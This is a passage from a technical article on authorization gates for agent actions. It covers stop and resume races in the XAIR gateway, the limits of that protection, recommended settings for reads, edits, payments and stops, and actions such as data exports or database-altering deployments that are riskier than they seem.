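Here 10:00:02 is later than 10:00:00, so XAIR blocks the old RESUME.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this by delaying a RESUME command by 40 milliseconds and sending a stop up to 60 milliseconds after it. They ran 330 trials in each of XAIR's two release modes. Without the extra condition, RESUME went out after the stop in 238 trials in one mode and 245 in the other. With the condition, RESUME never went out after the stop, and all valid commands in the control trials still went through. The researchers chose the timing, so the test doesn't show how often commands cross in a real plant.

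The protection has several limits:

- A stop can't call back a RESUME that has already left the gate.
- If XAIR fails to store the time of the stop, earlier start commands remain usable.
- A planner whose clock runs fast can make an old command appear newer than the stop.
- The condition blocks only earlier decisions. A planner that proposes RESUME again at 10:00:04 meets it, so if the conveyor has to stay stopped, somebody also has to change the line's mode.

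The operator also has to classify the actions correctly. XAIR checks an unclassified stop like any other command and may refuse it, while a RESUME misclassified as a stop skips the checks on state and age. In the mode that records authorizations in the store, stops don't appear in the log of authorized commands, so an auditor has to look for them in the gateway's release reports.

Stop actions in software are rarely as simple as stopping a conveyor, so having "stop" in an action's name does not justify skipping the checks.

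### Settings for four kinds of action

The right settings depend mainly on how much harm a wrong approval or a wrong refusal would do. In this table, an asterisk marks an inference from the evidence on each method, not a recommendation from a published design:

| Action | Facts to use | Version check | If a fact is missing | Trying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary document | Permissions at least as recent as the last edit | None* | Refuse for now* | Automatic* |
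| Reversible edit | Latest permissions, other facts up to a few minutes old* | The edited item, in the same step as the edit | Save as a draft for a person* | Automatic, a few times* |
| Payment | Latest values, at most seconds old* | Approval, recipient, amount and budget* | Refuse and tell a person* | Same key if the answer was lost, new approval if a fact changed |
| Stop | None | None, but the stop invalidates earlier start commands | Stop anyway | Repeat until the machine confirms* |

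The unmarked entries for reads and edits come from Google's Zanzibar and from conditional writes. The unmarked entries for payments come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for stops come from D'Agati and colleagues. A payment can also use a reservation. Li and colleagues require a reversible edit to have either a way to undo it or protection against carrying it out twice.

As before, ordinary reads need only sampled records, while payments need full records, which here include both decisions. For a stop, the gate should record when it released the command and when the machine confirmed it, but it must not hold the command back because the log is unavailable. These recommendations are also inferences.

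Some actions are riskier than their names suggest. Reading a file changes nothing, but once an agent sends someone a list of salaries, the disclosure can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues put bulk data exports in the same high-risk group as permanent deletions. An agent that reads confidential data and sends it outside the company should therefore use the same settings as payments, at least for the sending step.

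An edit can also become irreversible after a while. If an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop, it can correct the entry a minute later, but customers may already have bought at the wrong price. Deploying build 318 is reversible if it changes only code, because the team can go back to build 317. If it also deletes a column from the database, going back won't restore the data, and the gate should treat the deployment like a payment.
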